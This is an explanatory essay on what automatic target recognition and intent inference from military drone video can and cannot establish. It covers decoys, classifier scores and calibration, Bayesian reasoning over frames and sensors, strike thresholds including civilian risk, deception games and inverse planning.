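# Telling Decoys from Targets and Reading Human Intent in Military Video: What Automated Systems Can and Cannot Establish

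## Decoys, target recognition and intent: what the terms mean

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and classifies them. Armed forces run it on video from drones and surveillance aircraft, usually to point a human operator to vehicles and people. A decoy is an object made or placed so that an opponent mistakes it for a real military asset. Some developers claim that their software can do much more than find tank-shaped objects. Some say it can tell decoys from real equipment, and some say it can recognise what people on the ground intend to do.

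Suppose that a drone's camera shows a tank-shaped object at the edge of a field and two people standing beside it. A system could produce at least six separate claims about that picture:

1. A vehicle is present.
2. It is a tank of a given type, say a T-72.
3. It is a real tank.
4. It works.
5. The two people are soldiers.
6. They intend to attack.

The outline in the picture is good evidence of a shape, but everything on the list goes beyond that. If the object is painted plywood, even "a vehicle is present" is false. A burnt-out T-72 is a real tank that does not work, and an army can leave one in the open as a decoy. The people could be soldiers beside a wooden tank they put there, or farmers beside a working one. Two soldiers beside a working tank may be about to attack or may be about to surrender the tank.

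### Kinds of decoy

Iraqi soldiers found a similar scene in November 2016 at a training site north of Mosul that they had retaken from Islamic State. The site held wooden replicas of tanks and Humvees, with bearded mannequins to stand in for fighters, according to a Reuters dispatch in the South China Morning Post, *Islamic State uses wooden tanks and bearded mannequins in decoy attempts*. Real armoured vehicles were in the same warehouse as the replicas, an Iraqi army spokesman said in Military Times' *Islamic State used fake tanks to confuse airstrikes* (2016), so an observer could not have told them apart by location alone.

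Wooden and inflatable decoys copy an object's shape and colour and little more. Inflatable ones are cheap. In November 2026, TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* and El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* reported on an investigation by The Daily Telegraph into Chinese manufacturers that supply copies of Russian aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. Some of the aircraft copies cost a few hundred dollars.

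How convincing a copy is depends on the sensor. An object's signature is the pattern it presents to a given sensor, such as its shape in visible light or its heat in infrared. A plywood tank has roughly the right signature for a daylight camera but the wrong one for a thermal imager, so some makers build in heat sources. Some use materials that return a radar echo like the real vehicle's. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, describes a copy of the M270 rocket launcher that has both features. The Chinese makers advertise similar abilities, along with shelters that give off heat as though equipment stood inside. TechRadar and El Español both attribute these claims to the manufacturers.

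Robitaille mentions robotic decoys that imitate the movements of combat units as well as their appearance. Other decoys represent people. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported in November 2026 that Russian troops had parked pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. The Ukrainian agency thought the mannequins were probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, but said nobody had reliable data on whether they do. Decoys can also imitate electronic emissions. Military Times' *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024) describes a US Army exercise in August 2024 in which soldiers used $30 circuit boards to copy the emissions of a command post, a deception that video could neither support nor expose.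 Their commander told reporters that the opposing side used half its artillery on that location.

Armies have long used decoys. Troops in the American Civil War set out wooden "Quaker guns", and British workshops in the First World War built dummy tanks from timber frames and painted cloth. Inflatable tanks followed in the Second World War. Double agents and false radio traffic did most to mislead Germany before D-Day. Robitaille repeats the popular story that inflatable tanks also helped, but there is little evidence for it.

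Camouflage makes a real asset harder to detect or recognise, whereas a decoy attracts recognition to something that is not the asset. Military writing often groups the two. The Department of the Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010) treats hiding, blending, disguising, disrupting and decoying as one activity, which makes sense for a soldier trying to survive. Anyone judging recognition software has to distinguish them because they cause different errors. A successful decoy produces a false target, which is a decoy or civilian object that the system labels a real military target. Successful camouflage produces a missed target, which is a real target that the system overlooks or labels as something else.

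Software can be good at finding camouflaged targets but poor at rejecting decoys. The US Army trains its recognition models on imagery from many environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. That claim is about missed targets and has no direct bearing on whether the models mistake decoys for real ones.

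### The video pipeline

The process begins with a sensor, usually a daylight camera or a thermal imager, which delivers frames and data such as position, time and sometimes laser range. The software and the operator may receive different images. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, gives the example of software that receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second, with graphics laid over it. An operator checking the software's label may therefore be looking at a poorer image than the one the software used.

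The next step is detection, which traditionally has two stages. A fast first stage marks every region that stands out from its background, and a slower second stage discards the clutter and assigns a class to what remains. Neural networks learn both tasks from examples. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes this training for Lockheed Martin's satellite-image software. Analysts drew boxes around the objects of interest, labelled them, and corrected the labels by hand. They then trained the networks on most of the images and kept the rest to check the result.

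With video, a tracker then links detections from frame to frame, so the system treats a vehicle that appears in a hundred frames as one vehicle. Without tracking, a single rock could cause 30 false alarms a second, according to the textbook chapter. Tracking also lets the system change the label as the drone gets a better angle. But frames from the same angle are not independent evidence, so if an inflatable tank looks real from above, more frames from above will repeat the same mistake.

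Classification usually runs from coarse to fine, as in vehicle, then tank, then T-72, and the finer distinctions are much harder to make. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested a detector on 15 types of military vehicle and had camouflaged images for seven of them. Six of those seven share the same basic build, with a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. In that image set, foliage and netting interfered mainly with identifying the vehicle's type, and less with finding the vehicle.

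The system gives each label a score, such as "tank, 0.8". People tend to call this score confidence and read it as an 80% chance that the object is a tank. According to the textbook chapter, the score can be read as a probability only under certain conditions, one of which is that the training images are representative of the images in use. Engineers call a mismatch between the two sets of images domain shift, and an opponent who uses deception creates one on purpose.

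Finally, the system sends a report to a screen or passes it towards a weapon. A manager at the drone maker TAF Industries describes the first arrangement in *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, an October 2026 interview with РБК-Україна about how machine vision eases the workload of Ukrainian reconnaissance crews. The software highlights objects whose silhouette resembles a vehicle or a concealed position. The crew compares the scene with what it saw on earlier flights, and analysts at a command post review the video again and check it against other intelligence.

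The US Army app Shrike uses a drone's identification to prepare a complete request for artillery fire, which a person approves or rejects. Military Times quotes a general as saying that soldiers completed the process in under a minute, against an army standard of five to eight minutes. He also said that the app can recognise a netted vehicle from an exposed wheel or part of a windshield. Such an identification leaves most of the vehicle unexamined. With the American-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine uses, an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Some experts told the broadcaster that the Hornet could find and strike targets without a person, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that a human always authorises the strike.

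### A closed list of classes

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers train such a classifier on a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with the labels. An ordinary classifier can therefore return only the labels it was trained on. In an extreme case, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single class, which left only two possible labels, "person" and "vehicle". A system with only those labels would classify a rubber tank it detected as a vehicle and a mannequin as a person.

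The arithmetic behind many scores makes this worse than it sounds. A common design computes a raw match value for each class and then converts the values into shares that add up to 1, with a function known as softmax. Take invented match values of 5 for tank, 3 for armoured personnel carrier and 2 for truck. The score for tank is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e²) ≈ 0.84.

An object that matches every class less well might have values of 3, 1 and 0. Its score for tank is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), which is again 0.84, because the score depends only on the differences between the values. A high score can therefore mean that the object looks more like a tank than like a truck, even if it doesn't look much like either.

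Engineers can avoid forcing every object into a listed target class by adding a label for "other" or "background", letting the system return no decision, or scoring each class separately and discarding weak matches. These methods help with objects that don't resemble any particular target. They help less with a good decoy, because its maker has tried to give it the features that the classifier associates with the real thing, so the classifier will probably label it as whatever it imitates. Even an "other" label may not cover decoys, since in the textbook chapter's example it means any other type of main battle tank. Developers can also train a "decoy" class, provided that they have pictures of the decoys the system will encounter and that the sensor records some physical difference between those decoys and real targets.

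### Counting the errors

A verdict is the label a system gives an object or person. Testers count wrong verdicts by comparing each verdict with the truth or, in the textbook chapter's more careful wording, with expert opinion. In an invented example, a system examines 100 objects, of which 40 are real tanks and 60 are decoys or civilian vehicles.

| | Verdict "real target" | Any other verdict, or overlooked | Total |
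|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 36 | 4 (missed targets) | 40 |
| Decoys and civilian objects | 24 (false targets) | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The system found 36 of the 40 tanks, so its recall, also called probability of detection, is 90%. Its precision, the share of "real target" verdicts that are correct, is 36 out of 60, or 60%. A vendor could quote either figure for the same performance. The base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined, is 40% here. If it were lower, precision would also be lower, even if the software's error rate for each kind of object stayed the same.

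If an engineer lowers the score at which the system reports a target, it will miss fewer tanks but report more decoys. In the textbook chapter's extreme example, a system that declares a target at every pixel detects 100% of targets. De Cubber worried about false targets, such as software trained on military buses also labeling school buses as military.

Research papers often report a different figure, mean average precision (mAP). Testers first set how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. They usually measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and the conventional minimum is 0.5. They then gradually lower the score threshold, record precision at every level of recall, and average it. If there are several classes, they also average across those. The result runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding, locating and labelling, so it is not the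 percentage of correct verdicts. In one test on gas wells, Chern and colleagues reported an mAP of 92 and a precision of 84%. Their mAP rose when they relaxed the overlap requirement from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the software had not changed.

These measures cover deception only if the test includes decoys. The textbook chapter lists the number of detections on decoys as an extra term that a project may add, and it gives ignoring decoys and countermeasures as one reason test results fail to carry over to operations. Testers may also label certain objects "don't care", which means that detecting them does not affect the score. If decoys are labeled this way, a system could report every one of them as a tank without lowering its score.

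### Behaviour, intent and status

A behaviour label describes a person's visible action, such as "running" or "carrying a long object". Intent is what the person means to do, which an observer can only infer from behaviour and context. Status is a legal position in war, such as civilian or combatant for a person, or military objective for an object.

Established usage blurs the three. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a US programme named Dismount Identification Friend or Foe (a dismount is a person on foot), in which people counted as "identified" once the system had determined that they were carrying large weapons and not lumber or farm tools. The programme's name refers to allegiance, but the test covered only what people were carrying. Telling a rifle from a plank is useful, and it may be hard at a distance, but guards and hunters carry rifles too, and a soldier may carry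 a plank. The same chapter lists "a person planting an IED" (an improvised bomb) as an event for a system to detect. A camera can record somebody bending down and putting something into the ground, but showing that it is a bomb, and that the person knows it, requires further evidence.

A person's status can also change with little change in appearance. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is *hors de combat* and protected from attack, but still wears the same uniform. A mannequin has no status or intent, even if a detector labels it a person with high confidence.

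### What different kinds of evidence can show

Probability theory can be used to calculate how often a verdict will be right, but only if the error rates and the base rate are already known. Physical measurements can establish that a decoy and a tank differ in heat or radar echo under stated conditions. A system needs such a difference to tell them apart, but the difference doesn't prove that a fielded system does so. Measuring error rates requires controlled tests in which somebody knows which objects are real, and even a careful test predicts later performance only to the extent that later images resemble the test images.

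Decoys and errors are hardest to count in war, the setting that matters most. Photographs can prove that an army uses decoys, but they seldom show how many the other side recognized, and the people who release them usually have a stake in how they are interpreted. Trade figures can also mislead. TechRadar reports at least $121.8 million of Russian imports from China in the customs category that includes inflatable military products, but that category also covers camping equipment. Experiments with operators can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though usually with simulated stakes. Investigations of real strikes can reconstruct in detail what people saw, believed and did. They mostly follow strikes that went wrong, so they can explain how an error happened but are a poor guide to how often such errors happen.

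## How likely a verdict of "real target" is to be true

Testers start with objects they know and count the verdicts. An operator has the reverse problem, starting with a verdict and wanting to know about the object. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 3 to 1 means a 75% chance:

odds of "real" after the verdict = odds of "real" before it × likelihood ratio

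The odds before the verdict come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the share of real tanks that get the verdict "real" divided by the share of decoys that get it. If the ratio is 1, the verdict doesn't change the odds. If crews hide real tanks under netting and leave decoys in the open, decoys may get the verdict "real" more often than tanks do. The ratio is then below 1, and the verdict "real" is evidence of a decoy.

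A hypothetical classifier examines 100 objects and labels 90% of the real tanks among them "real". The table gives its precision for two mixtures of tanks and decoys and two qualities of decoy.

| | 10% of decoys pass (ratio 9) | 60% of decoys pass (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 real, 40 decoys (odds 3 to 2) | 54 of 58 verdicts correct: 93% | 54 of 78: 69% |
| 25 real, 75 decoys (odds 1 to 3) | 22.5 of 30: 75% | 22.5 of 67.5: 33% |

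The classifier finds 90% of the real tanks in all four cases, but its "real" verdicts range from nearly always right in one corner of the table to wrong two-thirds of the time in the opposite corner.

The army that sets out the decoys decides which corner applies, because it chooses their number and quality. Precision falls as more decoys pass as real targets, so 75 decoys of which 10% pass lower it as much as 12 or 13 of which 60% pass. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, accordingly described a missile attack by its number of warheads and its number of "undiscriminated" decoys, the ones the defence cannot tell from warheads.

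Better decoys cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. In a late 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, the founder of the decoy company Fog Defence, who fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, put the price of high-end inflatable armoured vehicles at $10,000 to $100,000 each, with heat sources and radio emitters costing extra. Suppose that $100,000 buys either ten good decoys, of which 60% pass as real, or a hundred cheap ones, of which 10% pass. Ten of the cheap decoys would pass, compared with six of the good ones, so the cheap ones would lower precision more. *Computational methods for decoy discrimination and optimal targeting in ballistic missile defense*, a dissertation on the same trade-off in missile defence, treats decoy quality as a variable and also analyses the problem from the deceiver's side, under limits on weight or volume.

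### Ten frames of the same mistake

Longer video can make a verdict of "real" seem much more certain if a program treats each frame as independent evidence. Suppose every real tank passes the test in a single frame, and so does one decoy in three. A pass then favours "real" by 3 to 1. For an object that passes in ten frames, the program multiplies the ten ratios and gets 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Even if three-quarters of the objects are decoys, it would report odds of nearly 20,000 to 1 that the object is real.

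But if all ten frames show the same misleading outline, one in three decoys still passes all ten, so the likelihood ratio is still 3 and the correct odds are even. However long the video runs, the likelihood ratio for an unbroken series of "real" verdicts cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of decoys that pass every frame.

Roboticists have the same difficulty with objects that aren't designed to deceive. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) described a robot that looks for doors and signs indoors. They pointed out that successive images are independent only to someone who knows both the object and its surroundings, including the lighting and anything blocking the view. They expected a stationary camera aimed at a still scene to provide no new information after a few images. Their robot therefore learns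 how strongly detections from neighbouring positions are related, and it detours to another viewpoint when it expects to gain enough information to justify the travel. In simulations and real trials, it detected objects better than the alternatives they compared it with. A drone can circle an object for the same reason, but this exposes a decoy only if the decoy looks wrong from some side.

Ordinary tests can easily miss the error. *Sequential image processing methods for improving semantic video segmentation algorithms* (2019) describes a common method, naive Bayes, that ignores dependence between frames, and cites earlier findings that it can choose the correct label even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Multiplying dependent evidence often leaves the label correct but exaggerates the odds in its favor. A test that only counts right and wrong labels will then miss the error, even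 though the reported odds may be thousands of times too high.

### Several sensors, one decoy

Adding a thermal imager to a daylight camera helps more than adding frames from the same camera, because a rock that looks like a tank is seldom as warm as one. Suppose each sensor passes 90% of real tanks and 10% of decoys. If their errors are unrelated, a pass from both has a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. If the same well-made decoys fool both sensors, 10% of decoys pass both, and the ratio is at most 9, no better than with the camera alone. The imager may still help indirectly by forcing decoy makers to pay for a heat source.

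Methods for combining classifiers differ in how they handle correlated outputs. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) starts from a rule that assumes independent classifiers, then adds a model of each classifier's behaviour, and finally a model of how their outputs vary together. In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) added up to four duplicate views to four datasets that describe each object by several sets of measurements, or views. The duplicates contained no new information, yet the average accuracy of two existing methods fell by 33.0 and 35.7 percentage points. The team's own method, which discounts views that agree too closely, lost 3.4 points. In a small artificial dataset, two near-copies of one view raised a simple averaging system's confidence on one class by 5.6 points,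 while its accuracy on that class fell by 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their data included no attempts at deception. Deception makes the problem harder because a system learns from past examples how its sensors' errors are correlated. A decoy that imitates a tank in visible light, heat and radar causes errors in all three at once, a pattern that may never have occurred in those examples.

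### The threshold for acting

How high the probability of "real" needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, call the two errors leakage, which is failing to shoot at a warhead, and false alarm, which is shooting at a decoy. Let p be the probability that the object is real, G the gain from attacking a real target instead of leaving it, and L the loss from attacking a false one instead of leaving it. Attacking pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

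p > L / (L + G)

Suppose the weapon always destroys what it hits and its price is the only cost. The threshold, meaning the probability of a real target above which firing is worthwhile, is then the weapon's price divided by the target's value. War on the Rocks gives $400 for a mass-produced Ukrainian attack drone, excluding its explosive and any special sensor, and $216,717 for an American Javelin missile in fiscal year 2021. If destroying a tank is worth $1 million to the attacker, the thresholds are about 0.04% and 22%. When the only possible mistake is hitting a plywood decoy, a verdict that is wrong two times in three can therefore be worth acting on with either weapon.

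False targets also include civilian vehicles, and the calculation changes if one may be present. Suppose an object has a 90% chance of being a tank, an 8% chance of being a decoy and a 2% chance of being a bus with people in it. Let the gain from hitting the tank be 20, the loss from hitting the decoy 1 and the loss from hitting the bus 1,000. The expected gain is 18 and the expected loss is just over 20, so an attack would do more harm than good on average, even though the object is 90% likely to be a tank. A single precision figure that groups decoys and buses together would obscure this risk. The law of war also imposes duties that apply even when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

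### Why a raw score cannot stand in for p

A classifier's score can serve as the probability in the formula only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the objects with a score of 0.8 turn out to be what the label says. An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. On a set of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that one method, ECML, chose the right digit 97.0% of the time but had a calibration error (the average gap between the scores and the share of correct answers) of 60.2%. Because so few answers were wrong, a gap that large means that the scores were far too low, averaging around 40%. A user with a threshold of 50% would have rejected many correct answers. Another method, SAEML, was about as accurate, at 96.8%, but had a calibration error of only 0.9%.

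Engineers can correct scores using a set of labelled examples, but the correction is valid only for that mixture of objects. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that scores often rest on the assumption that all classes are equally common. On a test set with as many decoys as tanks, a corrected score of 0.8 for "tank" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. Where three-quarters of the objects are decoys, the same ratio gives odds of 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, that the object is a tank, which is a probability of 57%.

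That adjustment requires the new base rate, which the opponent tries to conceal. It also assumes that decoys in the field score like those in the test.

### Decoys chosen because they pass

Suppose testers try ten decoy designs against a classifier. Nine pass as real 5% of the time and the tenth passes 55% of the time, so the average is 10%. An opponent who finds out which design works best will build only that one. With 25 tanks and 75 decoys, precision would then be 35%, rather than the 75% calculated from the average. The test measured each design correctly, but averaging the results assumes that the opponent picks designs at random.

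The Union of Concerned Scientists made a related objection to American missile-defence trials in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019). It concluded that no intercept test through 2018 had included the realistic decoys and other countermeasures the system should expect in an attack, so the trials had not shown that the system would succeed in one.

Retraining a classifier helps until a new decoy appears. The founder of Fog Defence, who has a commercial interest because he sells decoys, describes a window of first exposure in which a new decoy may succeed because no system has learned its signature. Once the other side has confirmed examples, it can train its software to label that signature as fake, and the maker needs a newer decoy. He expects the window to be short but says its length is unknown. He also calls the effect on classifiers a hypothesis, since outsiders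 cannot observe what military classifiers decide.

The classifier has a further weakness in this cycle, because an object can be labeled a decoy in the training data only after someone discovers that it was one. The best decoys go undiscovered and may be mislabeled as tanks.

A commander may therefore know only a range for the precision. If three-quarters of the objects are decoys and between 10% and 60% of the decoys pass as real, precision lies between 33% and 75%. The attack is worthwhile anywhere in that range if the threshold is 22%, and nowhere in it if the threshold is 90%. If the threshold is 50%, the decision depends on the decoys' pass rate, which the commander doesn't know.

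### A game between deceiver and detector

Game theory can treat the deceiver's choices as part of the problem. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) does this for computer networks, where defenders set up decoy machines called honeypots to attract intruders. Real machines are usually busy, and honeypots are usually idle. The defender can run a program that makes a honeypot look busy, or restrict a real machine to make it look idle. The intruder sees how busy a machine looks and has a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the appearance is false. The intruder then chooses whether to attack or leave.

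In the worked case, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of false appearances and 30% of honest ones. Compared with leaving a machine alone, the intruder gains 15 points by attacking a real one and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. By the formula above, attacking is worthwhile if the probability that the machine is real exceeds 22/37, or about 59%. Both sides know these numbers and the share of honeypots. The paper looks for equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

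If fewer than 9% of the machines are honeypots, the intruder attacks every machine, regardless of its appearance or the detector's result. Between 9% and 19%, the defender makes every machine look busy. The detector catches nine honeypots in ten, but it also raises false alarms on real machines, and these are so much more common than honeypots that the intruder does best to ignore the detector and attack. Above 67%, the intruder attacks nothing.

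The detector matters only between 19% and 67%. There the defender mixes honest and false appearances. When 28% of the machines are honeypots, the defender makes about half of the honeypots (53%) look busy and about 9% of the real machines look idle. Bayes' rule then gives these odds:

| What the intruder observes | Odds that the machine is real | Intruder's best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Looks busy, no alarm | 31 to 1 | Attack |
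| Looks busy, alarm | 22 to 15 | Attack 17% of the time |
| Looks idle, alarm | 22 to 15 | Attack 83% of the time |
| Looks idle, no alarm | 1 to 14 | Leave |

In the two middle rows, the odds equal the intruder's threshold, so attacking and leaving are equally good for the intruder. The defender chose the mixture to produce that result. The intruder also deliberately chose to attack 75% of real machines and 25% of honeypots however the defender disguises them, so the defender gains nothing by changing the disguises.

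Pawlick and colleagues also found that a better detector can help the deceiver. With 10% honeypots, an intruder with a poor detector attacks everything, including all the real machines. An intruder with a good detector sometimes holds back, which spares some real machines, and the defender cares more about those than about honeypots that fail to fool anybody. With 40% honeypots, the defender does best against the worst detector. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the defender presents its machines honestly at least half the time if the detector is tuned to catch most deceptions, even if it raises many false alarms, and at most half the time if a detector of equal quality is tuned to avoid false alarms.

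The model analyses incentives carefully but contains no battlefield data. Its disguises are free, which is nearly true of a computer program but not of a heated inflatable tank. The detector's error rates are fixed, so the defender cannot invest in a disguise that sets off fewer alarms, and neither side has to guess the other's numbers. Apart from the cost of disguises, an army facing new decoys is worse off than the model's intruder in each of these respects. In battle, each side's best plan probably still depends on the share of decoys, and disguising some real assets as decoys can probably still be sensible.

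### Can one sign settle the matter?

If a drone's camera shows grass through a gap in a tank's hull where the engine should be, the object seems to be a decoy, no matter how many of its other features are convincing. But passing every check on a list doesn't prove that an object is a real target, because somebody could have built a decoy to pass those checks.

Bayes' rule supports this asymmetry when a sign never appears on a real vehicle. The sign's likelihood ratio is then zero, so seeing it reduces the odds of "real" to zero, whatever they were before. Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015), an earlier version of the honeypot model, states that an alarm guarantees deception only if the detector never raises one on an honest object. Proving "real" in the same way would require a check that no decoy could pass, including decoys that nobody has built yet. Passing a check rules out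 only the decoys that would have failed it.

Few signs meet the strict condition. Suppose a sign appears on 50% of decoys and 1% of real tanks. If 75% of the objects are decoys, an object with the sign has an over 99% chance of being a decoy. If only 5% are decoys, the chance is 72%, and more than a quarter of the objects dismissed as decoys because of the sign would be real tanks.

Real vehicles show suspicious signs for ordinary reasons. A tank with its engine off may be cold. A damaged one may lack a track or sit at an odd angle, and a burnt-out one may lack most of the features on a checklist. The software can also misread a shadow as a gap. So even if real tanks never have a certain defect, the software will sometimes report that defect on a real tank.

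An opponent can also exploit the rule. Once an army learns that a visible seam or a patch of loose fabric makes the other side hold fire, it has a reason to put one on a working tank. Seeing fabric on the outside doesn't rule out steel underneath. The first half of the argument therefore gets weaker the easier it is to produce the sign on a real vehicle.

Some evidence can make a verdict of "real" nearly certain, though complete certainty may be out of reach. A vehicle that fires a shell and destroys something a kilometre away is not an inflatable. That observation has a huge likelihood ratio because no cheap decoy can do the same. A dozen checks of shape and colour can be much weaker evidence, since they may all test features the decoy's maker copied first. But seeing the vehicle fire only shows that it was real at that moment. If the drone loses sight of it for an hour, the crew can drive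 away and leave a decoy in its place.

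## What movement on video can reveal about intention

Software described as recognising intent has to work from what people visibly do. Inspecting a tank up close can show whether it is plywood, but an intention can't be checked that way because the person may lie about it, change their mind or not have decided yet.

### From pixels to a goal

The usual route from video to intent has four steps:

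1. A detector and a tracker give each person and vehicle a path across the ground.
2. A pose model estimates the positions of the person's joints, and an object detector labels whatever the person is holding.
3. An action classifier turns a few seconds of this into a behaviour label, such as "walking", "digging" or "carrying a long object".
4. Another program looks for a goal that would explain the sequence of labels.

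Only the first three steps describe what is visible. Any of them can go wrong, especially when a person is only a few pixels tall, but a bystander could correct the mistake. Step 4 infers a cause that nobody can see, which requires information that the video doesn't contain.

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, by Ramírez and Geffner, describes a program that starts from a list of actions that a person or another system has already recognised. The user must also supply a description of what each possible action does, a list of possible goals, and a probability for each goal before any action is seen. The program then ranks the goals on the list but cannot add new ones.

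Some movement labels imply intent. "Running" describes a movement, while "fleeing" adds a reason for it. Developers can also train a classifier on clips that people have marked "hostile" or "harmless", which merges the last two steps. The marks then contain the assumptions those people made about intent.

### Planning in reverse

A planning program takes a goal and works out a cheap way to reach it, where cost can mean distance, time or effort. Inverse planning starts from the behaviour and asks which goal would have made it a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote this as a form of Bayes' rule:

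P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is the probability of the goal before the person acts. The term before it is the probability that someone with that goal, in that place, would act as this person did. Calculating it requires a theory of how people choose actions. The standard theory is that they tend to choose low-effort ways of getting what they want, with some random error.

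For movement towards a place, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used a simple version of the theory. With a weight β added, as Ramírez and Geffner have in theirs, it reads:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. It measures how far out of their way the person has gone if that is their goal. Ramírez and Geffner define it as the difference in cost between the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that, for movement on a map, the two definitions give the same number whenever the observed route is longer than the shortest one.

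Suppose a driver has been on the road for 6 minutes. He is now 4 minutes from a military checkpoint and 5 minutes from a market. The quickest routes from his starting point take 10 minutes to the checkpoint and 9 minutes to the market.

| Possible goal | Driven so far | Still to go | Quickest from start | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the checkpoint | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to market | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

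With β set to 1 per minute, the path is e², or about 7.4, times as likely for a driver attacking the checkpoint as for one going to market. If 1 driver in 100 is an attacker and the rest are going to market, the odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, a probability of about 7%.

A program that assumes the two goals are equally likely beforehand would calculate an 88% chance of an attack from the same path, instead of 7%. Ramírez and Geffner assumed equal starting probabilities in their tests, as did Masters and Sardina. That is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but on this road it would greatly overstate the chance of an attack.

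The weight β matters almost as much. Masters and Sardina explain that it sets how strictly the observer assumes the person minimises the same costs as the observer's model. When β is 0.5, the probability of an attack is under 3%, and when it is 2, the probability is 36%. The observer can't tell from one drive past a camera which value suits this driver.

The minutes already driven also cancel out, since they are the same for both goals. Masters and Sardina showed that the ranking can be calculated from the starting point and the current position alone. They point out that an airport could therefore work out in advance which locations most suggest that a passenger is heading for a particular gate. But the ranking is also the same for a driver who went straight to a junction and one who circled the block for an hour before reaching it.

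Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of simulated problem. They generated action sequences from a hidden goal, revealed between 10% and 100% of the actions, and recorded whether the method ranked the hidden goal as most likely, alone or in a tie. In a puzzle with 20 possible words, the right word was always ranked first or tied for first when they used a planner that finds optimal plans. But with 10% of the actions revealed, an average of six words tied for first. In a kitchen problem with three possible meals, the right meal was ranked first or tied for first 88% of the time with 10% of the actions revealed, and every time once half were revealed. Even with all the actions revealed, an average of about 1.5 meals tied for first. These are good results, but the conditions were generous because the program received every revealed action correctly labelled and the true goal was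 always on its list.

### One movement, many aims

The driver could also be on his way home through the checkpoint. Until he reaches it, his path is the same as an attacker's, so no analysis of the route can separate the two. Suppose that of every 100 drivers, 1 is an attacker, 20 are going home through the checkpoint and 79 are going to market. The path raises the odds of both an attack and a trip home, relative to a trip to market, by the same factor of 7.4. The probability of an attack is then about 3%, and the probability that he is going home is 63%. Even if the path ruled out the market completely, the probability of an attack would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

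Adding more detailed goals doesn't solve this. Baker and colleagues note that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always be made to fit better than a simple one. For example, an analyst can account for every bend in a driver's route by inventing a stop at each. Their method sensibly gives complicated goals a lower starting probability, but the size of that penalty is another number that the footage doesn't determine.

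Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences. They treat a person as a combination of preferences and a "planner", which turns the preferences into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove the result in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the preferences are.

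Applied to a man who drives straight to the checkpoint, the result allows at least these explanations:

- He wants to reach it and plans well.
- He wants to stay away from it and always picks the worst possible route.
- He has no preferences at all and simply drives there.

More footage doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also found that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A description of the man who wants the opposite and plans perversely is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses both parts. The explanation without preferences is close to the shortest possible. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann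 also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

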